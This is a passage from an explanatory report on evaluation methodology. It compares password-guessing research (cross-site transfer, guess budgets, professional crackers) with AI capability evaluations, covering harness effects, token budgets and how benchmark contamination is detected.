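| Mail.ru to Taobao | 10.74 | 13.25 |
| Taobao to RockYou | 13.26 | 19.55 |
| Taobao to Mail.ru | 13.61 | 20.20 |

PassFlow transferred better than PassGPT to foreign passwords in the four pairs that started from Mail.ru or Taobao, though in one of them the margin was half a point. PassGPT did better in the two that started from RockYou. RockYou is the largest of the three lists, and PassGPT benefits more than PassFlow from extra data, so the source's size, as well as its culture, may have affected the result.

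PassFlow also had an advantage because it adjusts its later guesses according to which earlier ones succeeded, using information about the target gained during the test. This is realistic for an attacker who holds a list of stolen hashes and can see which guesses match. PassGPT got no such feedback, so the two models' test conditions differed somewhat. But feedback can't fully explain PassFlow's result, because PLR-GAN adjusts its guesses in a similar way and still lost 49 percent across cultures.

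FLA beat both PassGPT and PassFlow on all six pairs, so the reversal did not change which model was the most capable. It would matter to someone choosing between the other two.

### Do the models go beyond memorization?

Corrias and colleagues conclude from the cross-distribution tests that the models "go beyond simple memorization". The conclusion is right, but their same-source tests support it better. In those tests, FLA guessed 60 percent of the RockYou test passwords, all of which had been removed from its training data, so it could not have memorized them. Corrias and colleagues state no rule for handling overlap in the cross-distribution tests, so some of those matches may be passwords that were also in the training data.

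It is less clear how far the models go beyond memorization. FLA guessed 47 percent of the rarest 90 percent of test passwords, but many rare passwords may be slight variations of popular ones. Corrias and colleagues infer this from a plot of PassFlow's internal representation, in which rare passwords tended to cluster around popular ones. A model that has seen "iloveyou" can guess such a variation by adding a digit, without having learned much about the people on a new site.

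The Identity guesser built by Parish and colleagues measures how many passwords can be guessed by repetition alone. Over all 30 pairs of their six plain-text leaks, it guessed an average of 30.5 percent of passwords with at most 22 million guesses. A neural network of the same family as FLA averaged 40.8 percent with 300 million guesses, and the best program, a version of PCFG, averaged 47.4 percent. Repetition alone thus achieved about three-quarters of the neural network's score, though the network may have generated many of the same passwords without having memorized them.

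The results after training on 000webhost are better evidence of generalization. The Identity guesser's average fell by half, to 15.4 percent, while the neural network still averaged 39.6 percent, almost the same as its overall average. Part of this stability may come from the targets, because a model trained on 000webhost isn't tested on it, and 000webhost is one of the harder lists in the benchmark by Corrias and colleagues. But the Identity guesser had the same five targets, and the 24-point gap between the two must come from something other than repetition.

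Two leaks are also not fully independent, because the same people may have accounts on both sites. Parish and colleagues cite research in which 77 percent of users either reused a password or modified an existing one, and an older estimate that the average password is used on about six websites. If someone had the same password on RockYou and LinkedIn, a model that learned it from RockYou and matched it on LinkedIn has only guessed a password it already learned from that person. Deleting identical strings would remove that match, but users who added a "1" for the second site would remain in the data. To exclude shared users, researchers would have to link accounts through e-mail addresses, which Corrias and colleagues avoid to protect privacy.

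Similar password rules are another link between sites. LinkedIn, 000webhost, Taobao and the Italian e-mail service Libero all seem to have required at least six characters, and people tend to meet such requirements predictably, for instance by adding a digit at the end. A model can learn these habits from one site's passwords and use them to guess another's without any knowledge of the second site's users. This is real transfer, and an attacker would benefit from it, but it might not extend to a site with unusual rules.

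All eight leaks became public between 2009 and 2016. The three English-language lists in the cross-community tests span six years, so they include some change over time, but no result covers a password from the past decade. *PassGPT+* warns that existing models may struggle to generalize beyond the leaks they learned from, which applies to passwords from other periods as well as other places. *KAPG* includes a May 2020 leak from the mathematics site Mathway, where 12.5 percent of passwords consisted entirely of a common word, name or title, compared with 17.1 percent on RockYou. *KAPG* also lists "ppe", as in pandemic protective equipment, among the most frequent topical terms in the Mathway passwords, but its frequency may not reflect the pandemic because the same three letters occur in "pepper" and "zipper".

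### Other ways to build a cross-site test

The three studies answer different questions, largely because of how they chose their training data and references.

| | Corrias and colleagues | Parish and colleagues | *KAPG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in the cross-site tests | Five, in two groups of three | Six, in every pairing | Selected pairs from twelve |
| Training data | Nearly all of the source's training portion | The whole source leak | 180,000 or 1.8 million passwords |
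| Test data | Distinct passwords from a fixed 20 percent of the target | The whole target leak | 200,000 passwords, repeats kept |
| Guesses | 500 million | 1 million and 300 million | Estimated up to 10²⁵ |
| Target-trained reference | Yes | No | Only where a site is also in a same-site test |
| Check on memorization | Deletion within each leak | Identity guesser | None across sites |

Parish and colleagues never test a guesser on the site that it learned from, so the set of targets changes with the training site. This affects comparisons between training sites but not the ranking of guessers, which are all tested on the same pairs of sites. Guessers trained on RockYou averaged 30.3 percent on the other five leaks, and guessers trained on the survey site ClixSense averaged 33.7 percent with about a fifteenth as many passwords. Some of ClixSense's lead may come from an easier set of targets,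 because that set included RockYou. RockYou's passwords seem to have been easy to guess in this study too, since the Identity guesser got its best result on them, 56.7 percent after training on Twitter passwords.

The same problem affects Parish and colleagues' finding that guessers do better when the source resembles the target. They measured resemblance in two ways, by the mix of lengths and character types and by the number of shared passwords. Each measure correlated with the success rate at about 0.6, while the size of the training set did not correlate significantly. The finding is plausible and agrees with FLA's large losses on 000webhost. But a raw success rate also depends on how easy the target is, so correlating resemblance with transfer loss would have been a cleaner test.

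*KAPG* gives every source the same number of training passwords, which removes the doubt about training-set size that affects FLA's LinkedIn reference. Its test sets keep repeated passwords, so the passwords that people choose on every site count for more. This makes transfer look easier than it would in a test on distinct passwords.

*KAPG* reports in its summary an average improvement of 74.7 percent over "state-of-the-art models" in cross-site tests, against 36.5 percent on the same site. Those averages cover only three rivals: PCFG, a newer variant of it, and a Markov model called OMEN. The new model's match rates were about equal to those of the two strongest rivals, FLA and RFGuess, in both settings. The averages also depend heavily on one weak rival, PCFG. With 180,000 training passwords, the cross-site gain was 284 percent over PCFG but 7 percent over its newer variant. Percentage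 gains grow as a rival's score shrinks, so the larger cross-site average may reflect how badly PCFG transferred after so little training more than how well the new model did.

A smaller experiment in *KAPG* comes closer to a reference trained on the target. A password strength meter built on the same model was trained on passwords from the Chinese shop Dodonew and then rated RockYou passwords. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the actual popularity of those passwords. The correlation rose to 0.43 after the meter was given 10,000 RockYou passwords, 0.44 after 100,000 and 0.46 after a million. Because the meter and the target stayed the same, the gain of 0.04 can be attributed to the added target data.

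## How the number of attempts and the strength of the attacker change the score

Every match rate so far depends on an *attempt budget*, the number of guesses, tries, tokens or hours that a tester allows a system. For example, the neural network that Parish and colleagues tested clearly beat simply repeating the training passwords when it was allowed 300 million guesses, but not when it was allowed one million.

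### The cost of each new match

Hitaj and colleagues counted PassGAN's matches at eleven points between 10,000 and 50 billion generated guesses. The table gives six of these points, for the RockYou passwords that were not in the training data. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how many distinct guesses PassGAN needed for each additional match since the row above.

| Guesses generated | Distinct guesses | Match rate | Distinct guesses per new match |
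|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.86 million | 0.4% | 110 |
| 10 million | 7.1 million | 2.0% | 190 |
| 100 million | 53 million | 6.7% | 490 |
| 1 billion | 356 million | 15.1% | 1,800 |
| 10 billion | 2.2 billion | 26.0% | 8,300 |
| 50 billion | 7.1 billion | 34.2% | 30,500 |

PassGAN was the same in every row. It found 7 percent of these passwords within 100 million guesses and a third of them within 50 billion, so a tester's reported score would have depended on when they stopped.

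The returns diminish partly because simple passwords are guessed early and the rest take far more guesses. PassGAN also repeats itself more as it generates more guesses. About 97 percent of its first 10,000 guesses were distinct, but only about a tenth of its last 10 billion were new. Hitaj and colleagues describe both declines as slight, which seems inconsistent with their own counts.

However, each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the score, a pattern called log-linear growth. Going from 10 to 20 billion guesses added 3.5 percentage points, and going from 20 to 40 billion added another 3.5. The score was still rising when Hitaj and colleagues stopped, so 34.2 percent is not an upper limit on what PassGAN could guess.

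A comparison between two password-guessing systems means little unless both make the same number of guesses. PassGAN overtook FLA on the same passwords only after 6 billion guesses, eight times as many as FLA had made. Hitaj and colleagues had cut off FLA's list of guesses at a chosen probability, so their results don't show how many passwords FLA would have matched with 6 billion guesses.

Hitaj and colleagues defend the unequal comparison by arguing that the number of matches matters more than speed, because an attacker can run a fast tool first and a slower one afterwards, and because a cheap 8-terabyte drive can store about a trillion guesses. Their argument is reasonable if testing a guess takes very little computation, but the attacker must still hash every stored guess to check it, and some hash functions are deliberately slow.

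### Professional crackers and automated tools

An attacker's skill matters as well as the number of guesses. *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (Ur, Segreti and colleagues, 2015) compared analysts hired from the password-recovery firm KoreLogic with four automated methods: John the Ripper, HashCat, PCFG and a Markov model. Researchers had assumed that such methods approximate a real attacker, but had not tested this against professionals.

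The study used 13,345 passwords that people had created on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk for earlier research. Some only had to have eight characters, while others had to be much longer or mix several types of character. Ur and colleagues avoided the major leaks because KoreLogic's analysts would already have known most of the passwords in them. For the simplest kind of password, the researchers repeated the automated tests with 30,000 real ones from RockYou and Yahoo to check that the Mechanical Turk passwords were realistic, and got roughly the same results.

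A tool's configuration made a large difference to how many passwords it guessed. On the "complex" passwords, which needed at least eight characters and all four character types, HashCat guessed about 2 percent with a standard set of rules and 30 percent with an expert user's rules. John the Ripper rose from under 3 percent to 29 percent. Many earlier studies had relied on default settings, so they probably underestimated how easily an expert could guess the passwords.

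The ranking of the tools also depended on the number of guesses. After a billion guesses, PCFG had cracked 20 percent of the complex passwords, while John the Ripper and HashCat had each cracked under 3 percent. John the Ripper reached about 30 percent after almost a trillion guesses, and HashCat did so after more than 10 trillion.

With 100 trillion guesses, the professionals did better than any single automated method. They guessed 44 percent of the complex passwords. On passwords of at least 16 characters, they guessed 33 percent, while HashCat, the best automated method, guessed a little over 20 percent. On another set of long passwords, the professionals took the lead only after more than 10 trillion guesses. Around then, an analyst revised their rules based on the passwords guessed so far, and their score jumped.

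Ur and colleagues closed most of the gap by combining the four methods, counting a password as guessed if any of them guessed it. Up to about 10 trillion guesses, the professionals never did much better than this combination and often did worse. Combining works because different methods succeed on different passwords. Hitaj and colleagues give the extreme example of "pookypooky", which PassGAN produced after about 100 million guesses. FLA would have needed about 10²⁹ guesses, by its own estimate.

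The combined score has an advantage because each of the four methods gets the full number of guesses, but the effect seems small. The combination guessed 30 percent of the complex passwords with just under 100 billion guesses per method, or less than 400 billion in total, while John the Ripper alone needed almost a trillion. The professionals also had an advantage, because they had studied half of each set of long passwords beforehand. Their scores on the other half are therefore closer to a reference trained on the target than to a test of transfer.

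The same number of guesses can take far more time and money with one method than with another. In three days, HashCat made 10¹⁵ guesses on a graphics card worth about $500, while the Markov model, which ran on research code, made 10¹⁰ on a $10,000 server. Ur and colleagues compared methods only at equal numbers of guesses, but an attacker with three days would care more about how many guesses each method could make in that time.

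### How a weak setup hides an AI capability

*Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes to get a system's best performance. For a language model, this includes choosing the prompt, the tools and the harness (the software that connects the model to the task). A poor harness can lower a model's score as much as default rules lowered HashCat's.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, is a clear example, although it doesn't test anything dangerous. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes November results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. The model scored 100 percent with an adapted setup and 70.3 percent with the standard one. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses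 to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has fuller results for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
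| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

More reasoning greatly improved scores with the standard setup, apart from an unexplained dip at low effort, but it never made up for the setup's missing features. At maximum effort, the model still scored 34 points lower than with the adapted setup and no reasoning. Spending more money did not help either. The most expensive run in the table scored 35.2 percent, and the cheapest scored 98.6 percent.

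A weak setup can also hide an ability completely. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels once OpenAI's own harness retained its reasoning and condensed its history. According to The Decoder, the same model scored 7.8 percent on the benchmark with the official setup, because that harness discarded its reasoning after each action.

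ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and now reports both scores. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the adapted score is usually more relevant, because a person misusing a model would probably have the features its developer built for it.

### Token limits and repeated tries

AI agents work through a task in many steps, usually with a limit on how many tokens (word fragments) they can read and write. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Folkerts and colleagues in which cyber agents improved log-linearly as their token use grew by orders of magnitude. PassGAN's last few results follow the same pattern. If an evaluator stops an agent while its score is still rising, the result applies only to that token budget and is not an upper limit on the agent's ability.

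Scores do not always keep rising with a larger budget; ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that they typically level off as a model's thinking time increases. Evaluators therefore need to test several budgets to see which happens. Scores that level off under a poor setup may rise again under a better one.

Kirgis and colleagues collected other ways a test can understate an agent's ability, many found by reading logs of what agents did. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. Where a time limit interrupted the agents, small differences in efficiency produced large differences in accuracy. A scoring bug in one set of tasks led to a 16 percent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On an airline customer-service benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty or ambiguous tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50 percent for leading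 agents.

The airline score counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded on all five of its tries. That is sensible for customer service, where every customer expects a correct answer, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 10 percent chance per try, ten tries give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, but the chance of five successes in five tries is only 0.001 percent. An agent could therefore look useless by the airline standard, which requires success on every try, and still be dangerous to a target it can attack repeatedly.

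The formula can also exaggerate the danger. A model that always solves the same one task in ten and never solves the other nine also averages 10 percent, but extra tries don't raise its score. Repeated tries also help little if the attacker can't tell which one worked. A password cracker can check each guess against a hash, but a novice with ten different answers to a laboratory question may have no way to identify the right one.

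### Whose budget should the test use?

A very large budget can instead make a model look too dangerous. If evaluators spend tens of thousands of dollars and have experts refine the setup for weeks, the score may reflect those resources more than what a plausible attacker could do. A company might then restrict a model because of a danger that only a well-funded laboratory could produce.

Password researchers can deal with this by first choosing a threat and then setting the number of guesses to match, since a password that is safe from one attacker may be easy for another to guess. Someone guessing at a login page usually faces a limit on attempts, so only the first few guesses matter. Someone with stolen hashes can make 10¹⁴ guesses within hours if the site used a fast hash function, according to Ur and colleagues, but far fewer if it used a slow one.

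AI evaluators can apply the same reasoning to the thresholds in a company's safety framework. If a threshold concerns help for novices, the budget should cover what a novice could afford and set up, including tools others have already built. If it concerns state attackers, the evaluator may well have fewer resources than they do. Kirgis and colleagues add that the effect of a token limit depends on the purpose of the test. A limit that stops an agent early distorts a test of its general capacity for cyberattacks. If the test is of one combination of model, harness and budget, the score is accurate but may not apply to other settings.

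A stated budget can still leave out much of the effort. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 contest, using an open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The nine hours don't include compressing the model or training it further. If a dangerous system took as much preparation, the computing time needed to run it would be the right budget for someone who obtained a finished copy, but much too low for someone who had to build it.

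A test limited to what a misuser could afford on release day may understate what the same money buys a few months later, which is a good reason to test above that limit as well. In the benchmark charts that Mowshowitz discusses, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models reached about the same top scores as Anthropic's best models at a much lower price.

Evaluators can publish scores at several guessing budgets, as Hitaj and colleagues did for PassGAN, and state which kind of attacker each budget represents. A reader who expects a better-funded attacker can then use the score for that attacker.

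## How a language model may already have seen the test

Hitaj and colleagues could remove PassGAN's training passwords from its test set. Evaluators of general-purpose language models can rarely do the same, because the training data can run to trillions of words and most companies keep it secret. Even with a full copy, an evaluator who searched only for exact matches would miss much of the test material that appears there in different wording.

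An exact comparison suits passwords well because a login page accepts only the exact password. But a test question keeps the same answer when someone rewords it, translates it or explains the solution on a forum, so an exact comparison can miss these versions. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect contamination, lists four ways a test item can enter the training data: word for word, as a paraphrase, through the document behind the question, or through a later discussion of the benchmark. Each inflates scores to a different degree.

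Test items can also enter the training data at either of two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. In *post-training*, developers refine the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers to practice problems. Agents with internet access can also look up solutions during the test, and searching the training data would not reveal this.

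### PassGPT+ starts from a general language model

Password research now has a version of this problem. Earlier models such as PassGAN and PassGPT started from random settings and learned only from leaked passwords, so researchers knew all their training data. *PassGPT+*, from September 2026, instead starts from GPT-2 and trains it further on 9.5 million RockYou passwords. OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of web text. People often build passwords out of words, so that earlier training should help the model guess them.

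To avoid overlap between the password lists, the researchers removed every training password from the RockYou test, and every RockYou password from a second test drawn from a list published in 2020. With 100 million guesses, the model matched 22.5 percent of the passwords in the RockYou test and 17.7 percent in the second, or 79 percent of its RockYou rate.

The researchers never discuss which passwords were already in GPT-2's training data, even in their section on limitations. RockYou had been public for about ten years when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so GPT-2's web text may have included some of the passwords that the researchers treat as unseen. The second list may have the same problem. The researchers call it a 2020 leak, but they cite a GitHub collection of wordlists, which could include passwords from older breaches.

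The researchers argue that their model did not simply memorize RockYou. Its score on the 2020 list came closer to its RockYou score as the number of guesses grew, and they would expect the opposite from a model that had memorized. However, both tests exclude the RockYou training passwords, so a model that only repeated them would score zero on both. The argument also does not apply to GPT-2's earlier training.

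That earlier training probably has little effect on particular passwords. GPT-2 normally processes text in chunks of several letters, but PassGPT+ feeds it single characters, so a password that appeared in GPT-2's training text as one or two chunks would be harder to reproduce. Web pages are also more likely to quote popular passwords than the millions of rare ones in the tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the company did not publish GPT-2's training text.

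The older PassGPT matched 19.4 percent of its RockYou test, but comparing it with the new network doesn't help much because PassGPT was smaller and made one pass through the training data instead of three. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how much each change contributed. Training the new network from random weights would show the total benefit of GPT-2's pretraining, but some of that benefit could still come from particular passwords in the web text.

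### Searching the training data for matching text

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. It requires a copy of the data, so usually only the developer can do it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large collections of text, uses a typical scoring rule. It cuts each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and calculates:

share matched = pieces that appear in the training data ÷ all pieces of the question

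A question counts as clean below 20 percent, "dirty" at 80 percent or above, and suspicious in between. A high share is strong evidence that the model trained on the question's text, though not necessarily on its answer.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, describes a search of all their training data for eight-word sequences from the benchmarks it reports. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026 percent of documents matched. The paper acknowledges that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training collection translated into 36 languages, warns that translated test items can escape such a search and still inflate scores. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search tool that also accepts words with similar meanings, lists 36 test questions that this tool flagged but exact search had marked as clean.

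Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these searches miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few capable models whose training data is public, for problems equivalent to test items. The search covered all of the post-training data and 1 percent of the pretraining data, and a language model judged whether the closest matches were equivalent. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems in a set from the contest site CodeForces. No standard filter they tried would have removed more than 6.5 percent of these equivalents. Together, the filters would have removed 10.9 percent for CodeForces and 0.6 percent for MBPP.

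Researchers found at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the post-training data for the language model Olmo. Olmo's developers, who had reported ZebraLogic scores, have since fixed the error. They had run their own filter on the data, which shows that even careful developers can miss exact copies.

The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it looks. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the training example is more general. One of their examples is a function that flattens a nested list. Any large collection of code will contain many versions of this routine exercise, and a model that learned from them has arguably just learned to program.

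In more worrying experiments, they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimate for real training data, accuracy on the unduplicated half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories did not change, but this is weak evidence that the gain was confined to MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance there.

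Deleting the passwords that appeared in both PassGAN's training and test sets left a score based only on passwords it had not seen in training. If the same is done with a language model's benchmark, the score on the remaining items may still be too high, because exposure to some items can help the model with others. A cross-distribution test addresses this problem.

Outsiders sometimes search the web instead of the training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) audited six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in March 2026. They searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For 13.8 percent of the questions, the results contained the correct answer and more than 30 percent of the question's eight-word sequences. A model could therefore have trained on those questions, but the search doesn't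 show whether any of the six did. They also estimate that exposure adds about 4 points to MMLU scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, without measuring the effect.

### Asking the model to complete or recite test items

Evaluators who can only send questions to a model can hide part of a test item and ask the model for the missing text. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one of the wrong answers to each question and, in a separate test, one long word in the question itself. They counted a question as memorized if the model supplied the missing word or at least half the words of the missing answer. On average, 72.5 percent of questions met this standard.

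That number is almost certainly too high. The audit assumes that a model without prior exposure would supply the missing word about 0.002 percent of the time, as if it drew at random from a dictionary. But a model can often infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question tend to follow a pattern. The audit needed a comparison set of questions written after the models were trained, to show how often they could fill such gaps by inference. The models also reproduced a hidden wrong answer exactly in 14.2 percent of cases, which is better evidence of memorization but lacks the same comparison.

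DeepSeek-R1's results also look faulty. It had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6 percent, but no exact matches in either test, and in another part of the audit it answered only 29 percent of MMLU questions correctly. The audit attributes this pattern to a special kind of memorization, but an error in how the software read the model's answers would be a simpler explanation.

Reciting a whole test item is strong evidence that a model has seen the test. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models, which have been through pretraining but not the main post-training. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model will often continue with more questions in the same style, and the researchers checked whether these were real items from the same test that were not in the prompt.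 They counted an item only if the model reproduced the entire question, all the options and the correct answer, apart from differences in capitalization and spacing.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval with their official solutions, including a typo in one problem. It also reproduced 85.4 percent of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced item as wrong.

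| Base model | HumanEval recited | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last under the adjustment, which assumes that it would have failed every recited item if it had not seen it. That is very unlikely. Calculated from the published figures, ERNIE's score on the OpenBookQA items it did not recite was about 97 percent, almost the same as its overall score of 98.6 percent. On GSM8K it solved roughly 86 percent of the unrecited problems and 92 percent of the recited ones. Either ERNIE can solve most of these problems without having seen them, or it had also trained on many of the items it did not recite. The recitations prove that it was exposed to the tests,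 but the true inflation could be anywhere from very small to the full 16.6 points.

The method can also produce false alarms. Each of the four models reproduced 12 to 15 percent of WinoGrande, a set of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model given one sentence can produce the other even if it was not in the training data, so Qin and colleagues tell readers to disregard those matches. The method also works best on base models, which many companies never release.

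*Excess Separability* describes a statistical test that doesn't require the model to recite the benchmark. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to the benchmark's questions in their published order and in shuffled orders. If the published order is clearly more probable, the model trained on the benchmark as a file. Evaluators need access to the model's probabilities to run the test, and it misses paraphrases and items that entered the training data one at a time.

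### Changing the questions

Evaluators can also reword a question, or change its numbers, and see whether the model still answers correctly. They need only access to the model and someone to write the new versions. If the model relies on the original wording, its score should fall.

The clearest demonstration is a controlled experiment in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, January 2026). The researchers trained language models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The models were tiny by current standards, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded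 the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, because the models had memorized the solutions without learning any usable mathematics from them.

A hundred copies of the test set come to about 140 million tokens, which is 2 percent of the largest model's training data and about 20 percent of the smallest's. This is a far larger share than a commercial model would get by accident. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold may be lower for them, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to leading models. The uncontaminated models could solve almost none of the problems, so models this small may have been unable to learn a method from the solutions. This probably explains why, unlike the much larger Olmo 3, they did not improve on items they had not trained on.

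The experiment also shows that a model can have seen the test without scoring much higher on it. Training on a single copy of the test set made the official solutions more predictable to almost every model than, by the researchers' estimates, any amount of training without it could. Yet even ten copies barely raised the number of correct answers. An evaluator who finds signs of exposure therefore still has to show that it changed the score.

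Rewording gives less clear results with larger models. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions to describe the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy across the six models fell from 61.5 to 54.5 percent. The researchers interpret this drop of 7 points as a sign that the models rely on familiar wording. But an indirect description adds a step to the problem, so the new questions may simply be harder. The drop was largest, at 19.8 points, in law and ethics. Ethics belongs to the humanities, which had the lowest contamination of the four subject groups in the audit's other two tests, so the three tests agree less well than the researchers claim.

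Qin and colleagues report a similar comparison for coding agents. The model Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8 percent of attempts on 89 programming tasks, and in 68.0 percent on versions with slightly changed requirements or starting code. Here too, some of the changes may have made the tasks harder.

Evaluators could separate the two effects by making the same kind of change to questions that are certainly new to the model:

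effect of familiarity = drop on possibly exposed questions − drop on new questions

The drop on new questions plays the same part as the target-trained reference in password research. Neither study includes such a comparison.

### Newer questions and freshly written ones

A model can't have trained on a question that didn't exist during its training. Evaluators can therefore use contest problems or software bugs dated after the model's training ended. Companies usually announce when training ended, but outsiders can't verify the date.

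A conclusion can change when models are tested on problems they cannot have seen, as in *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code. Kadam tested ten techniques on HumanEval+, an expanded version of HumanEval that is probably contaminated. For the two models that did best without help, almost every technique reduced the share of correct programs, in one case by 9.94 percentage points. On programming contests held after all the models' training had ended, no technique made a clear difference. One possible reason is that the techniques interfered with solutions the models recalled from training. Kadam also points out that the strongest models were already near the maximum on HumanEval+, so their scores could fall much further than they could rise.

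Dated questions have their own weaknesses. A new contest problem may be a variation on an old one. This year's contests may be harder than last year's, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the earlier score was inflated. The questions also can't be assumed unseen once a company trains a newer model.

Experts can instead write new questions and keep them private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 programming tasks written by professional engineers, who could not use bugs that had already been fixed publicly. The researchers keep 76 tasks private and checked all 100 for similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets. The best of seven leading models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3 percent, and the weakest scored about 32 percent.

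Memorized solutions probably contribute almost nothing to these scores, but the scores can't show how much contamination inflates results elsewhere. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final tasks partly because current models found them difficult, which lowers the scores regardless of what the models had seen. Almost all the tasks also involve public software, so models may have trained on the surrounding code even though the required change is new. Each test also sends the private tasks to the company that runs the model, and the evaluator has to trust the company not to train on them.

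### Why "none detected" does not mean clean

Every one of these methods can miss contamination. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the training data contains an equivalent of some test question. They apply a filter that catches 6.5 percent of such equivalents, the best rate that Spiesberger and colleagues measured, and it finds nothing. If the filter never raises a false alarm, the chance that an equivalent is present falls only to about 48 percent:

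0.5 × 0.935 ÷ (0.5 × 0.935 + 0.5) = 0.483

Results also depend on how strict the matching rule is. None of the four base models reproduced a complete item, with question and answer options, from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. When Qin and colleagues required a match on the question alone, MiMo's rate rose from zero to 4.7 percent. They state that finding no match does not show that the training data was free of test items.

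Later training can also hide the evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the copied test set. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning can erase much of the statistical trace that detectors look for. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most existing detectors do little better than chance when the test items enter during reinforcement learning, and proposes a more sensitive detector.

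A report of no contamination is useful only if it also states how often the method detects known contamination. Evaluators can measure this by testing the method on models they have deliberately contaminated, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, but the result may not hold for a much larger model with different training.

### SWE-bench and its replacement

SWE-bench shows how hard it can be to tell contamination from other faults in a test. A model has to fix reported bugs from 12 public Python projects, and a fix counts if it passes tests that the model can't see. The original fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked, and it became the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI tracks this ability as part of its safety framework, so the quality of the benchmark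 affected safety assessments as well as rankings.

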